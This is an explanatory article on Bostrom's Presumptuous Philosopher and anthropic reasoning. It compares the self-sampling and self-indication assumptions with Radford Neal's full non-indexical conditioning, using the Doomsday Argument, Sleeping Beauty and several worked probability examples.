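# Full non-indexical conditioning and Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher

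## What is the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, and how do the two standard rules answer it?

The Presumptuous Philosopher is a thought experiment about how much a person may conclude from their existence alone. It is part of anthropic reasoning, the study of evidence that people can have only because they are there to gather it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented it in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) as an objection to a rule under which your own existence counts as evidence that the universe has many observers. An observer is any being that can reason about its own situation, such as a human or a member of another intelligent species. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) cite the thought experiment as a difficulty for anyone who uses the single example of Earth to estimate how common life is elsewhere.

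In Bostrom's version, the year is 2100 and physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. Both theories say the universe is finite, but T1 says it contains a trillion trillion (10²⁴) observers, while T2 says it is far bigger and contains a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶). Theoretical considerations favour neither, so the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because T2 is already about a trillion times likelier than T1, solely on the ground that it has more observers. Bostrom is sceptical of this argument.

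The statistician Radford Neal restated the case with smaller numbers in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Theory A predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and theory B predicts about ten. Ordinary evidence leaves the two equally plausible, so the odds of A over B (the probability of A divided by the probability of B) start at 1. If species have the same average population under both theories, A has a trillion times as many observers as B, the same ratio as in Bostrom's version.

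### Two rules for reasoning about oneself

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the old odds of theory A against theory B by the probability of the evidence if A is true, and divides by its probability if B is true. The difficulty is deciding what the evidence is. Both theories make it certain that observers exist, so that fact doesn't change the odds. But you also know that you are one of those observers, and that you are here and not somewhere else. Philosophers call this indexical information, meaning information about which observer you are, or where and when you are, rather than about what the world contains.

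One rule for handling it is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set you regard yourself as drawn from. Bostrom motivates it with a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red, with a prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this much should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell. This doesn't require that the prisoners were assigned to cells by lot, because SSA is only a way of assigning probabilities. The rule also has a scientific motive. In a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, including the mistaken ones, so the fact that someone has seen a certain result is not evidence for anything. But if most observers see accurately and you may treat yourself as a typical observer, you can trust your own observations.

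Under the other rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In its usual exact form, you multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. People who accept SSA may accept or reject SIA. Neal writes SSA−SIA for SSA alone and SSA+SIA for the two together; many later authors call the pair SIA.

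Now apply them to theories A and B, with all observers as the reference class. Suppose the theories agree about what observers are typically like, so that the same fraction *s* of them have evidence like yours on either theory. Then:

SSA alone: odds of A over B = 1 × (*s* / *s*) = 1

SSA with SIA: odds of A over B = (10¹³ / 10) × (*s* / *s*) = 10¹²

Someone who uses SSA alone waits for the experiment, but adding SIA makes them nearly certain of a theory only because it predicts many more observers, which is the presumptuous verdict.

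Odds of that size are very hard to shift. Suppose the experiment goes against A, and the chance of a misleading result is one in a million. The result cuts the odds by a factor of about a million, which still leaves A a million times likelier than B. To bring the odds to even, the experiment would need an error rate of one in a trillion. Neal argues that no experiment is that reliable, because the chance of fraud, incompetence or freak luck is surely much greater. The philosopher would therefore attribute the result to error and, given those odds, would be reasoning correctly.

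### Why the choice of reference class matters

SSA alone gives the modest answer here, but it has a defect that Neal brings out in a few lines of algebra. Let C be the reference class and D the set of observers who have exactly your data. Write C(A) for the number of observers in the class if A is true, and so on. On SSA the chance that you would have your data is the fraction of the class that has it, D(A)/C(A) on theory A and D(B)/C(B) on theory B. With equal priors,

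SSA alone: odds = [D(A) / C(A)] ÷ [D(B) / C(B)]

If you choose a different class, C(A) and C(B) change, and in general the odds change with them. Adding SIA multiplies each side by the size of the class:

SSA with SIA: odds = [C(A) × D(A) / C(A)] ÷ [C(B) × D(B) / C(B)] = D(A) ÷ D(B)

The choice of reference class no longer affects the answer, provided the class is broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you have observed.

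The physicist Ken Olum illustrates the difference in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10; on tails he creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees in other rooms. You find that you are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If the reference class includes chimpanzees, SSA alone makes heads a hundred times likelier than tails, because on tails only one observer in a hundred is in your position. If it excludes them, the odds are even. So the odds depend on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you already know you are not a chimpanzee. Adding SIA makes the odds even in both cases, because heads and tails each produce ten humans.

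Bostrom accepts that the reference class has unclear borders (he lists gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals and superintelligent computers among the doubtful cases) and compares choosing a class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a choice of reference class expresses, if anything, an ethical judgement. Brewer and colleagues hold that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is at least as large as the population in question. That advice would seem to include the chimpanzees, which would bring back the hundred-to-one odds that Olum finds absurd.

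### The Doomsday Argument

The best-known reason for wanting SIA is that it defeats the Doomsday Argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter. In Neal's version, humanity either dies out fairly soon, after 10¹¹ humans in all, or colonises the galaxy and reaches a total of 10¹⁴. You think the two outcomes are equally likely, and you know your birth rank is roughly 60 billion (6 × 10¹⁰).

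On SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you were equally likely to have any birth rank, so the chance of having yours is 1/10¹¹ if the total is small and 1/10¹⁴ if it is large. The odds of the larger future therefore fall from 1 to 1/1,000, and its probability from a half to about 0.001, without any evidence about specific dangers such as asteroids or weapons.

SIA reverses the shift exactly. Before you take account of your birth rank, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of humans it predicts, which raises the odds of the larger future to 1,000 to 1. Taking account of your birth rank then divides the odds by 1,000, which returns them to 1 to 1. Your estimate of the danger again depends only on your evidence about threats such as asteroids and wars.

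Neal regards the doomsday conclusion as plainly wrong, whatever the flaw in the argument. He imagines archaeologists discovering that an extra 10¹¹ people lived in ancient China. Your birth rank rises to 1.6 × 10¹¹, the smaller total must rise to about 2 × 10¹¹, and the odds of colonising the galaxy double from 1/1,000 to 1/500. It is hard to see why the excavation should affect those odds. By the same logic, a person who learns that an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and who will be the last to die, should start doubting the accepted figures for how many people have ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept a mild form of this inference, but add that a real survivor's knowledge of past populations would far outweigh it.

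Sleeping Beauty is another puzzle that draws people to SIA. An experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Under SSA alone, as philosophers have usually applied it, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 on waking; adding SIA changes this to 1/3. If the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads, and Beauty would do best to bet using that figure. Neal finds the case for 1/3 conclusive.

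None of this helps the philosopher in Bostrom's story. SIA cancels the doomsday shift because you know your birth rank among humans. A matching shift against theory A would require knowing your rank among all observers in the cosmos, which nobody knows. So nothing offsets the boost from SIA, leaving what Bostrom calls "a raw bias towards populous worlds".

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, disputes this step. He thinks the philosopher is "completely unreasonable" but SIA is sound. He argues that any property the same number of people would have on either theory can serve in place of a birth rank. His example is being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute in April 2002. If both theories put the same number of observers in such a region, finding yourself there favours the smaller universe by just enough to cancel SIA's preference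 for the larger one. In Neal's terms, Monton assumes that D(A) equals D(B). That is easy to grant when the rival hypotheses concern humanity's future, since both share the same past, but it is much less obvious for two universes of different sizes, because the larger one has more places where someone with your evidence might exist.

### Olum against Bostrom and Ćirković

Olum's defence of SIA (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2002) rests on treating possible observers in the same way as actual ones. Suppose God's coin now produces ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, all human. Olum compares this with two experiments on a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks ten or a thousand people at random. If you are picked, you should think tails about a hundred times likelier than heads. In the second, she has decided to include you whatever happens, so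 you learn nothing about the coin from being picked. Olum holds that creation resembles the random draw, because everyone created can reason in the same way, whereas a guaranteed place would mean that God was bound to create you in particular.

Bostrom takes the opposite view. Only people who exist can regard themselves as samples, so it is no coincidence that you turn out to exist, and you could never have discovered that you didn't. On this view, your existence is evidence only against theories that make it unlikely that there would be any observers at all. He adds that a follower of SIA must assign probability one to the universe being infinite rather than finite, based on a fact they can know without investigating the universe.

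Olum argues that the Presumptuous Philosopher is right if the two theories are about equally likely before anyone counts observers, though he also raises the possibility of giving large universes a lower prior. He compares the case to one in which everyone accepts a single theory that many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others. Everyone would then expect to be in a large one.

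In their 2003 reply, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković call the philosopher's conclusion "something close to a reductio" and extend the story. The two theories now agree on the size of the universe, but one predicts a density of observers a trillion times higher. The philosopher bets on that theory, staking ten thousand dollars to win one thousand. An experiment that gives the wrong result one time in a million then favors the other theory. He still puts the odds at a million to one in his theory's favor and takes the same bet again. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that "SIA is a blind alley".

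The sequel makes the philosopher's stubbornness vivid, but Bostrom and Ćirković stipulate that he loses. By his own odds, he would hardly ever lose, and a second independent failure would bring him to even odds, so a defender of SIA can say the story describes extraordinary bad luck. The remaining objection is the intuition that nobody should have held such odds in the first place. Neal also noticed that Bostrom and Ćirković treat a difference in size and a difference in density as the same problem, without discussing whether they are.

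### Neal's dilemma

Rejecting SIA does not prevent presumptuous conclusions. In *Another presumptuous philosopher*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2022) changes Bostrom's story so that humans are known to be alone in the universe and certain to survive until the end of time. The theories now differ over when time ends, and so over whether there will be a trillion trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SSA alone can tell the physicists to cancel their experiment because the theory with fewer observers is a trillion times likelier. This is the Doomsday Argument in another setting. A follower of SIA would leave the physicists' odds unchanged.

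Neal faced the same choice in 2006. He thought SSA with SIA gave the right answers about Sleeping Beauty, the Doomsday Argument and the trustworthiness of observations in a vast universe, but it also led to an apparently absurd certainty about theory A. SSA alone avoided that certainty, but he considered its answers about Beauty and doomsday wrong, and they depended on an arbitrary reference class. He proposed replacing both rules with full non-indexical conditioning, which means updating on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists.

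## What is full non-indexical conditioning, and when does it agree with SIA?

Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you update on everything you remember, including details that seem irrelevant to the question. Your evidence is that someone in the universe has all these memories, and you leave out the indexical fact that this person is you. You compare theories by applying Bayes' rule to this evidence.

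The requirement to use every memory comes from ordinary statistics. Neal observes that a person predicting tomorrow's weather can ignore the name of their kindergarten teacher, because including it wouldn't change the forecast. Leaving evidence out is convenient, but safe only when you can tell which evidence is irrelevant. People disagree about which evidence is irrelevant in anthropic puzzles, so he recommends including everything.

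In practice, Neal divides your memories into two groups. Conditioning on your scientific memories, which you may share with many people, gives what a physicist would ordinarily call the prior probabilities of the theories. That is why the odds in the Presumptuous Philosopher problem can start at 1. The rest of your memories make you unique, and under FNC you then consider how likely each theory makes it that someone has them.

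Full non-indexical conditioning leaves out the fact that the person with your memories is you, so it doesn't need a reference class. You only need to estimate the probability that a person with certain memories exists. That probability may reflect physical randomness, or just our inability to work out all the consequences of a theory. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, defends a similar restriction on other grounds. It argues that if the rationality of your beliefs depends only on your mental state at the time, then essentially indexical information is never evidence about non-indexical matters.

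Ignoring who you are may seem to break the rule of using all the evidence, so Neal considers what the missing evidence would have to be. He supposes that everyone has a unique "essence" as well as memories, and somehow knows which essence is theirs. Conditioning on the existence of someone with your memories and your essence gives the same results as SSA alone, provided that extra observers don't make your essence more likely to exist. Neal sees no reason to believe in essences unless the answers without them prove implausible. He also thinks that anyone who believed in them would find it hard to avoid accepting SIA as well, which would make the essences pointless.

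### The recruitment example

Neal tests the rule on a case that doesn't involve cosmology. An experimenter recruits you and an unknown number of other people. You know the experiment's budget is small, so you consider every total *n* from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each subject goes to a separate room and flips a fair coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails (HTT). What should you now believe about *n*?

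Suppose you condition only on some subject having recorded HTT. Each subject has a 1 in 8 chance of that sequence, so the chance that at least one of *n* subjects gets it is 1 − (7/8)^n. This is 0.125 for one subject and about 0.93 for twenty. Rescaling the values for *n* = 1 to 20 so that they sum to one gives a probability of 0.0093 for one subject and 0.0690 for twenty.

These figures look wrong for two reasons. You were bound to record some sequence, so the particular one you got shouldn't be evidence about *n*. And your recruitment should favour large experiments more strongly than this.

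Indexical information fixes the problem. If the experimenter draws subjects from a pool of M people, your chance of selection is n/M, and your chance of then flipping HTT is 1/8 whatever the value of *n*. M and the 1/8 cancel when you rescale, which leaves

probability of *n* subjects = n / (1 + 2 + … + 20) = n/210

The probabilities now run from 0.0048 for one subject to 0.0952 for twenty. Twenty subjects are twenty times as likely as one, whereas in the first calculation they were only about seven times as likely.

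FNC gives the same answer without using the word "you". The person who recorded HTT has your age, hair colour and taste in music, and went to a school just like yours. Let *q* be the very small chance that any given subject has all these characteristics. The chance that a given subject has them and also flips HTT is q/8, so the chance that at least one of *n* subjects does is almost exactly n × q/8. When you rescale, *q* and the 8 cancel, and the answer is again n/210.

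The first calculation fails because HTT is so common. In a large group, several people will probably record it, but one is enough to make it true that somebody did. A description that includes a lifetime of memories will almost never fit two subjects, so each extra subject adds the same amount to the chance that somebody fits it.

FNC can explain how anyone can trust an observation in a large universe, which is what Bostrom wanted SSA for. Neal puts the chance that a scientific observation is wrong at one in a billion or more in almost every case, and thinks the observable universe quite likely has more than a billion inhabited planets. Somebody has therefore probably made a badly misleading measurement of almost anything. Under FNC, though, you condition on someone having your reading together with all your other memories. If the instrument gives the wrong one of two possible readings once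 in a billion times, such a person is about a billion times more likely to exist if the reading is correct, so you can trust the instrument without regarding yourself as a random sample.

### The general formula

Suppose a theory implies N observers who might have had your memories, and each independently has a chance ε of having them. The chance that one of these candidates lacks your memories is 1 − ε, and the chance that they all do is (1 − ε)^N. So

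probability that someone has your memories = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

When εN is much smaller than 1, this is very close to εN. The two differ only because εN overcounts cases in which two or more observers have your memories, and such cases are then extremely rare.

Let N(A) be the number of candidates if theory A is true and N(B) the number if theory B is true, with the same ε and equal priors. Then:

FNC: odds of A over B = [1 − (1 − ε)^N(A)] ÷ [1 − (1 − ε)^N(B)]

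SSA with SIA: odds of A over B = εN(A) ÷ εN(B) = N(A) ÷ N(B)

The second line is the earlier SIA result, with ε in place of *s*. When εN is tiny under both theories, the two lines give practically the same answer. A theory with a trillion times as many candidates then gains a factor of a trillion under either rule.

SIA compares hypotheses by the expected number of people with your memories, while FNC compares them by the probability that there is at least one. These figures are almost equal as long as the universe is unlikely to contain a duplicate, meaning another observer with exactly the same memories as you. If duplicates are common, the figures differ significantly.

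### Where the agreement ends

This example assumes one candidate for each intelligent species in the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, which gives ten trillion under theory A and ten under theory B. The values of ε below are illustrative and do not come from Neal.

| Chance ε per candidate | Someone has your memories if A is true | Someone has your memories if B is true | FNC odds of A over B | SIA odds of A over B |
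|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁹ | about 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁶ | almost 1 | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁵ | 10¹² |
| 1/2 | almost 1 | 0.999 | about 1.001 | 10¹² |

If ε is one in a million, theory A leads you to expect ten million people with your memories, but FNC uses only the probability that there is at least one, which is nearly 1. Multiplying A's population by another trillion would therefore leave the odds in favor of A at 10⁵ to 1. If ε is 1/2, theory B's ten candidates almost certainly include someone with your memories too, so the sizes of the two populations hardly affect the odds.

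The probability has then saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that more observers cannot raise it noticeably. For small ε, it starts to level off when N is around 1/ε, where it is about 63 per cent. Neal notes that, because of this ceiling, FNC's preference for an infinite universe over one a few billion light years across is very large but finite, whereas SIA's appears to be infinite.

Cosmologists have arrived at the same formula independently. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) imagine a universe that goes through a series of cycles, some red and some blue, each with a chance *p* of containing an observing system. If you see red, you know for certain only that at least one red cycle contains an observer, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. They think that in a small universe, where your data are effectively unique,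 it makes no practical difference whether you use this impersonal probability or one about what you in particular will see.

The choice matters in a very large universe because the impersonal probability approaches 1 on every theory that allows your data. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, give this as a reason not to condition on existence alone. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, similarly thinks FNC works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a large enough multiverse. The online essay *Anthropics* describes a further difficulty, that duplicates can let a follower of FNC predict which way their probabilities will change over time.

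### How large a universe would need to be

Whether FNC agrees with SIA in practice therefore depends on how likely duplicates are. Neal roughly estimated how large a universe they would require. He assumed that life-bearing planets are common and that their biology always resembles Earth's, which makes duplicates easier to produce. He then counted the ways a human-like being could differ from you.

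The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. If only 1 per cent of them could vary in a similar species, and only 1 per cent of those variations had a noticeable effect, there would be about 10^180,000 possible distinguishable individuals. Memories allow far more variety. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and if each of them, along with its thousands of connections, stores just one bit of useful information, there are 2 to the power of 10¹¹, or about 10^30,000,000,000, possible sets of memories.

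He compared this with a generous estimate of the population of the observable universe, which has about 10¹¹ galaxies with about 10¹¹ stars each. If every star had an inhabited planet, with 10¹⁰ observers at a time and 10¹⁰ generations of them, there would be 10⁴² observers. The universe would therefore have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe for there to be a good chance that it contained another person with your memories.

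The calculation is crude because it treats every pattern of memories as equally likely, while real memories are full of regularities. But the conclusion would hold even if only one neuron in a million carried an independent bit. There would still be about 10^30,000 sets of memories, far more than the 10⁴² observers. An ordinary multiverse would also have far too few observers for duplicates to be a realistic possibility, on Neal's original figures. For a version of string theory with 10⁶⁰⁰ universes, he allows up to 10³⁵⁰ galaxies per universe and gets an upper limit of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ observers.

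So in any finite universe of the sizes people normally discuss, FNC is well within the proportional regime and its answers match SIA's. An infinite universe with the same kind of variety everywhere would contain duplicates no matter how small ε was, and Neal excludes that case from his main argument.

### Sleeping Beauty, the sailor's child and doomsday

In Sleeping Beauty, where an experimenter wakes Beauty once after heads and twice after tails, FNC gives heads a probability of almost exactly 1/3. Neal points out that no two awakenings will be exactly alike: a fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will differ enough to affect her thoughts slightly. Let ε be the tiny chance that any one awakening produces exactly the experience she is having now. That experience occurs at least once with probability ε after heads and 2ε − ε² after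 tails, so her probability for heads is 1/(3 − ε). The result depends on these small differences. If every awakening were certain to feel exactly the same, ε would be 1 and the formula would give 1/2. Neal says that identical awakenings are arguably impossible in principle, and that the usual description of the experiment doesn't justify assuming them.

It may still seem odd that the answer depends on a fly. Neal offers a parallel case, the Sailor's Child, in which nobody loses any memories. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. On tails he will have a child with each woman, and on heads only with the one whose port comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't yet read. You are his child and know all this, but you don't know which port comes first or whether you have a half-sibling.

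Your mother was certain to have a child by him if the coin landed tails, but had only an even chance if it landed heads. Someone with your memories was therefore twice as likely to exist on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you later find a copy of the book and see that your city comes first, you learn that your birth was certain either way, and the probability returns to 1/2. Two children with different mothers in different cities would obviously have different experiences, whereas insisting on such differences between Beauty's awakenings seems fussy. The comparison makes FNC's answer to Sleeping Beauty more persuasive, although someone who thinks Beauty's awakenings could be identical may deny that the cases are alike.

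FNC blocks the Doomsday Argument because your birth rank is among your memories, and the chance that someone with your memories exists doesn't depend on how many humans are born later. The odds of a short future versus a long one therefore don't change.

### Which observers count

N in the formula includes only observers who might have had your memories. Neal illustrates this with the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. Bacteria outnumber humans on Earth by about 10²¹ to one, so a follower of SIA must first multiply the odds of the theory by 10²¹ to account for the extra observers. SSA then reduces the odds by the same factor, because if bacteria are observers, a randomly chosen observer is very unlikely to be human. The two steps cancel, and the theory is as implausible as it was at the start.

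Someone who uses SSA alone, with all intelligent beings as the reference class, takes only the second step and must divide the theory's already low odds by 10²¹ simply because they are not a bacterium. Neal remarks that using SSA alone looks presumptuous in this case.

FNC never changes the odds, because you remember a human life, and intelligence in bacteria would not make it more likely that a human with your memories exists. Likewise, the ten trillion species in theory A of the Presumptuous Philosopher problem support the theory only to the extent that they could have produced someone with your memories. If most of them lived beneath the ice of frozen moons and never saw a star, FNC would not count them in its favor.

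## Does Neal accept the presumptuous verdict?

Neal defends the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning when two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers fill it. He suspends judgement when they agree on the density but differ in the size. Bostrom and Ćirković describe a case of each kind and reject the philosopher's reasoning in both. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković had already distinguished the two versions. He preferred the one about density because it allows theories to be compared within the observable region even if the universe is infinite, but he thought the philosopher was wrong there too.

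### Theories that differ in density

Neal's example uses a 1983 proposal by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik that earth-like planets can form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where a star's orbital motion nearly keeps pace with the spiral arms. Such stars occupy a fraction *f* of the galaxy, perhaps between 0.01 and 0.1. The rival theory is that planets form everywhere. The example here takes *f* = 0.1 and assumes that ordinary evidence leaves the two theories equally plausible. Neal also assumes, for now, that species around different stars never meet or detect one another, since any contact would be direct evidence about their density.

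Let C be the number of earth-like planets if they form everywhere, each with a tiny chance ε of producing someone with your memories. The chance that such a person exists is about εC on the rival theory and 0.1 × εC on Marochnik's, so FNC gives Marochnik's theory odds of 0.1. Astronomers then find that the sun lies in the special region. This was certain on Marochnik's theory but had a chance of only 0.1 on the rival, so the odds rise tenfold, to 1. The odds are now even because the two theories predict equally many planets inside the region, and planets outside it no longer count, since nobody living on one would remember finding their sun inside the region.

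Someone who uses SSA alone, with all intelligent observers as the reference class, starts with odds of 1, because both theories make it practically certain that observers exist somewhere. The measurement raises the odds to 10. Leslie thought it obvious that a theory should gain support by correctly predicting where the sun is. Everyone agrees that the measurement multiplies the odds by ten, but they disagree about what the odds were before it.

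Neal defends the lower figure with a comparison. Suppose one theory is that a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes, and another is that it lives in all lakes. Finding the fish in a nearby acidic lake doesn't help you choose between them; you would have to look in a lake that isn't acidic. Olum gets the same even odds by imagining that both kinds of galaxy exist and are equally common. Half the planets in a position like ours would then belong to galaxies with few planets, so we couldn't infer from our position which kind of galaxy we live in. Ćirković objects that Olum's reason for giving Marochnik's theory low initial odds is SIA restated, so the example can't support SIA. The objection is fair, and someone who distrusts FNC could make a similar one against Neal.

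The FNC calculation also rests on some unstated assumptions. You have probably seen photographs of distant galaxies, which would look different if taken from another galaxy, so only planets in our galaxy could have produced you. The calculation therefore assumes that Marochnik's theory holds for our galaxy in particular. If you knew that ours was an exception with planets everywhere, the odds wouldn't change. Even a planet elsewhere in our galaxy might differ too much from Earth, in its chemical elements or its night sky, to produce a person with your memories. Neal compares this to guessing from photographs whether a house is in India or Canada. An expert could tell, but someone who can't must treat both as possible. Similarly, ε partly reflects your ignorance of what planets in each region are like.

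### The star-beings

Neal checks the result independently by imagining companion observers, who share all your evidence and should therefore reach your conclusions. These companions are intelligent patterns of plasma and magnetic fields, with about a dozen living in the atmosphere of every star. Marochnik's theory and its rival predict the same number of them.

The star-beings in the sun start with even odds on Marochnik's theory and then discover humans on a nearby planet. The theory allows such a planet around only a tenth as many stars, and the star-beings don't yet know whether the sun is one of them, so the discovery lowers their odds for the theory to 0.1. When they learn the sun's position, the odds return to 1. They need neither SIA nor FNC for this, because an observer outside the universe examining the same star would reason the same way.

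Using SSA alone, humans who count only planet-dwellers in their reference class end up with odds of 10, while star-beings who count only star-beings end up with odds of 1, even though the two groups have talked and share all their evidence.

They can restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one reference class. If each star has only a dozen star-beings, planet-dwellers vastly outnumber them, so a random observer is about ten times more likely to be a star-being if Marochnik's theory is true than if it is false. The star-beings must therefore favour his theory by 10 to 1 before they observe anything. Finding humans makes their odds even, and locating the sun returns them to 10 to 1, which matches the humans' odds.

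But suppose that each star has trillions of star-beings, enough to outnumber planet-dwellers on either theory. Being a star-being is then unsurprising, while being human is ten times less likely if Marochnik is right. The humans' odds for Marochnik's theory start at 0.1 and finish at 1. The table gives the odds for his theory once each group knows that the other exists.

| Rule and reference class | Humans, before and after locating the sun | Star-beings, before and after locating the sun |
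|---|---|---|
| FNC | 0.1, then 1 | 0.1, then 1 |
| SSA alone, own kind only | 1, then 10 | 0.1, then 1 |
| SSA alone, both kinds, few star-beings | 1, then 10 | 1, then 10 |
| SSA alone, both kinds, very many star-beings | 0.1, then 1 | 0.1, then 1 |

Between these extremes, the final odds vary with the number of star-beings. They would be about 1.8 if there were as many star-beings as the planet-dwellers that the rival theory predicts. So under SSA alone, a conclusion about where planets form depends on how many beings don't live on planets.

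Neal admits that this doesn't refute SSA alone, because a shared reference class makes it consistent. But the star-beings example does undermine the use of the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In this setting, the philosopher's conclusion looks wrong only to someone who would also let a star-being favour Marochnik's theory merely because it is a star-being, which is the same kind of reasoning as in the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom, who doesn't think anyone has definitely refuted the Doomsday Argument, could accept that inference.

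The value of *f* in the story need not be 0.1. In Bostrom and Ćirković's density case, one theory predicts a trillion times more observers in the same space. A star-being who found an inhabited planet beside its own star would favour that theory by a trillion to one on ordinary evidence. The companion argument therefore supports the extreme verdict as well as the mild one. Neal recognises that a preference of ten or a hundred to one is easy to accept but that a trillion to one may still cause unease, so he looks for a case in which FNC seems to go too far.

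### An unchecked calculation

Suppose you use Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy contains about a thousand earth-like planets. You think there is a 9 per cent chance (odds of about 1/10) that Einstein's theory would give a different answer, so you redo the calculation with it and get a billion. You haven't checked your work, and about one in ten such calculations contains a mistake.

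If Newton's theory was good enough, the new figure had a probability of about 10 per cent, because only a mistake could have produced it. If it wasn't good enough, a different figure was almost certain. The result multiplies the odds against the Newtonian calculation by ten, to about 1, so a thousand planets and a billion planets are now about equally plausible.

FNC then multiplies the odds for a billion planets by a million, because a million times more planets could have produced someone with your memories. You become almost certain that your second calculation is right before you have checked it for errors. Neal calls this kind of case troubling for an advocate of FNC.

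Neal replies that you could reasonably trust the second calculation without checking it if its result had closely matched a quantity that physicists had already measured precisely. The number of planets has no such measured value to match, and FNC simply favours more of them. But more planets are only one way to make your existence more likely. Life might also start more easily on each planet, or develop intelligence more often. If something limits how common intelligent species can be, these explanations compete, and FNC gives less support to any one of them.

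### The limit from contact between species

Neal finds the limit by dropping the assumption that species never meet. You remember a world in which no aliens have colonised Earth or made themselves known. Conditions that favour the evolution of humans also favour other species that might have interfered, so someone with your memories is most likely to exist if such conditions are neither too rare nor too common. In his model,

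probability that someone with your memories exists = *p* × exp(−*gpV*)

Here *p* is the chance that a person with your memories arises if no other species interferes. You don't know *p* because it depends on unsettled theories about planets, life and intelligence. The same unknowns govern how often other species arise, so their density is proportional to *p*. The factor *g* measures how likely those species are to interfere, given how long civilisations last, how easy interstellar travel is and how often anyone wants to explore. (Neal writes *f* for *g*, which would clash with Marochnik's fraction.) *V* adds up all the places and times from which a species could have reached or signalled to Earth by now, giving more weight to those where species are more likely to arise and to affect us.

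The product *gpV* is then the expected number of species that interfere. If they act independently, the chance that none interferes is exp(−*gpV*), by the standard Poisson formula for rare events. As *p* grows, the first factor rises and the second falls. The slope of the whole expression is exp(−*gpV*) × (1 − *gpV*), which is zero when *gpV* = 1, so your existence is most probable when you would expect one interfering species. Raising *p* tenfold, from *gpV* = 0.1 to *gpV* = 1, makes your existence about four times as likely, but raising it tenfold again makes your existence about 800 times less likely.

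An extreme case shows how this could remove the presumption. Suppose you know so little about how often planets produce intelligent life that every power of ten over an enormous range seems equally plausible. A billion planets with a given chance of intelligent life produce as many species as a thousand planets with a million times that chance. FNC then favors neither of your two calculations, but under FNC you would think intelligence is rarer on each planet if the larger one is right.

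Neal's example assumes less extreme ignorance, with a 95 per cent range for *p* that spans a factor of 10⁵. Before FNC, one component of *p*, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, has an average value of 0.111. Without interference, FNC raises this average to 0.137. FNC raises it only to 0.116 if *V* is 1 (on a scale where *gp* is typically about 1 before FNC), and leaves it at 0.111 if *V* is 10. FNC still changes your estimate of *p* as a whole, but it barely affects this component.

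The reply also gives some reason for pessimism about whether technological civilisations survive. FNC also favours smaller values of *g*, because species that seldom interfere are less likely to have prevented your existence, and one component of *g* is the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. In the same example, a component of *g* that averages 0.111 beforehand falls to 0.089 when *V* is 10. Neal calls this disturbing, although the pessimism is far milder than the Doomsday Argument's and comes from the observation that we have seen no aliens.

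Ćirković also argues that the density of observers has an upper limit. Thinking uses energy, so a planetary system can't support 10⁹⁹ observers, and he concludes that SIA is at best of limited use. But SIA applies only when other things are equal, and they aren't equal when there is physical evidence against crowding. A follower of SIA or FNC can take the limit into account, as Neal does.

The limit removes more presumption in some cases than in others. The gap between a thousand planets and a billion is wider than the whole range Neal allows for *p*, so his example doesn't show that the million-to-one preference disappears. If *gpV* were far below one in a million with a thousand planets, multiplying the planets by a million would still make your existence almost a million times likelier. In Bostrom and Ćirković's density case, both theories make another civilisation within our horizon very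 improbable, so interference hardly matters and FNC still gives odds of about a trillion to one. Neal's only remaining defence in that case is his appeal to the star-beings, who agree with the philosopher.

### Theories that differ in size

Now suppose that theory A implies 10²⁴ galaxies and theory B implies 10¹², with the same density of observers. Someone with your memories is a trillion times more likely to exist somewhere if A is true, so FNC turns even odds into a trillion to one in favor of A. This result doesn't depend on how often planets form or life begins, as long as the theories agree on those rates. Contact between species doesn't offset the preference for A, because the additional galaxies are too far away to affect us.

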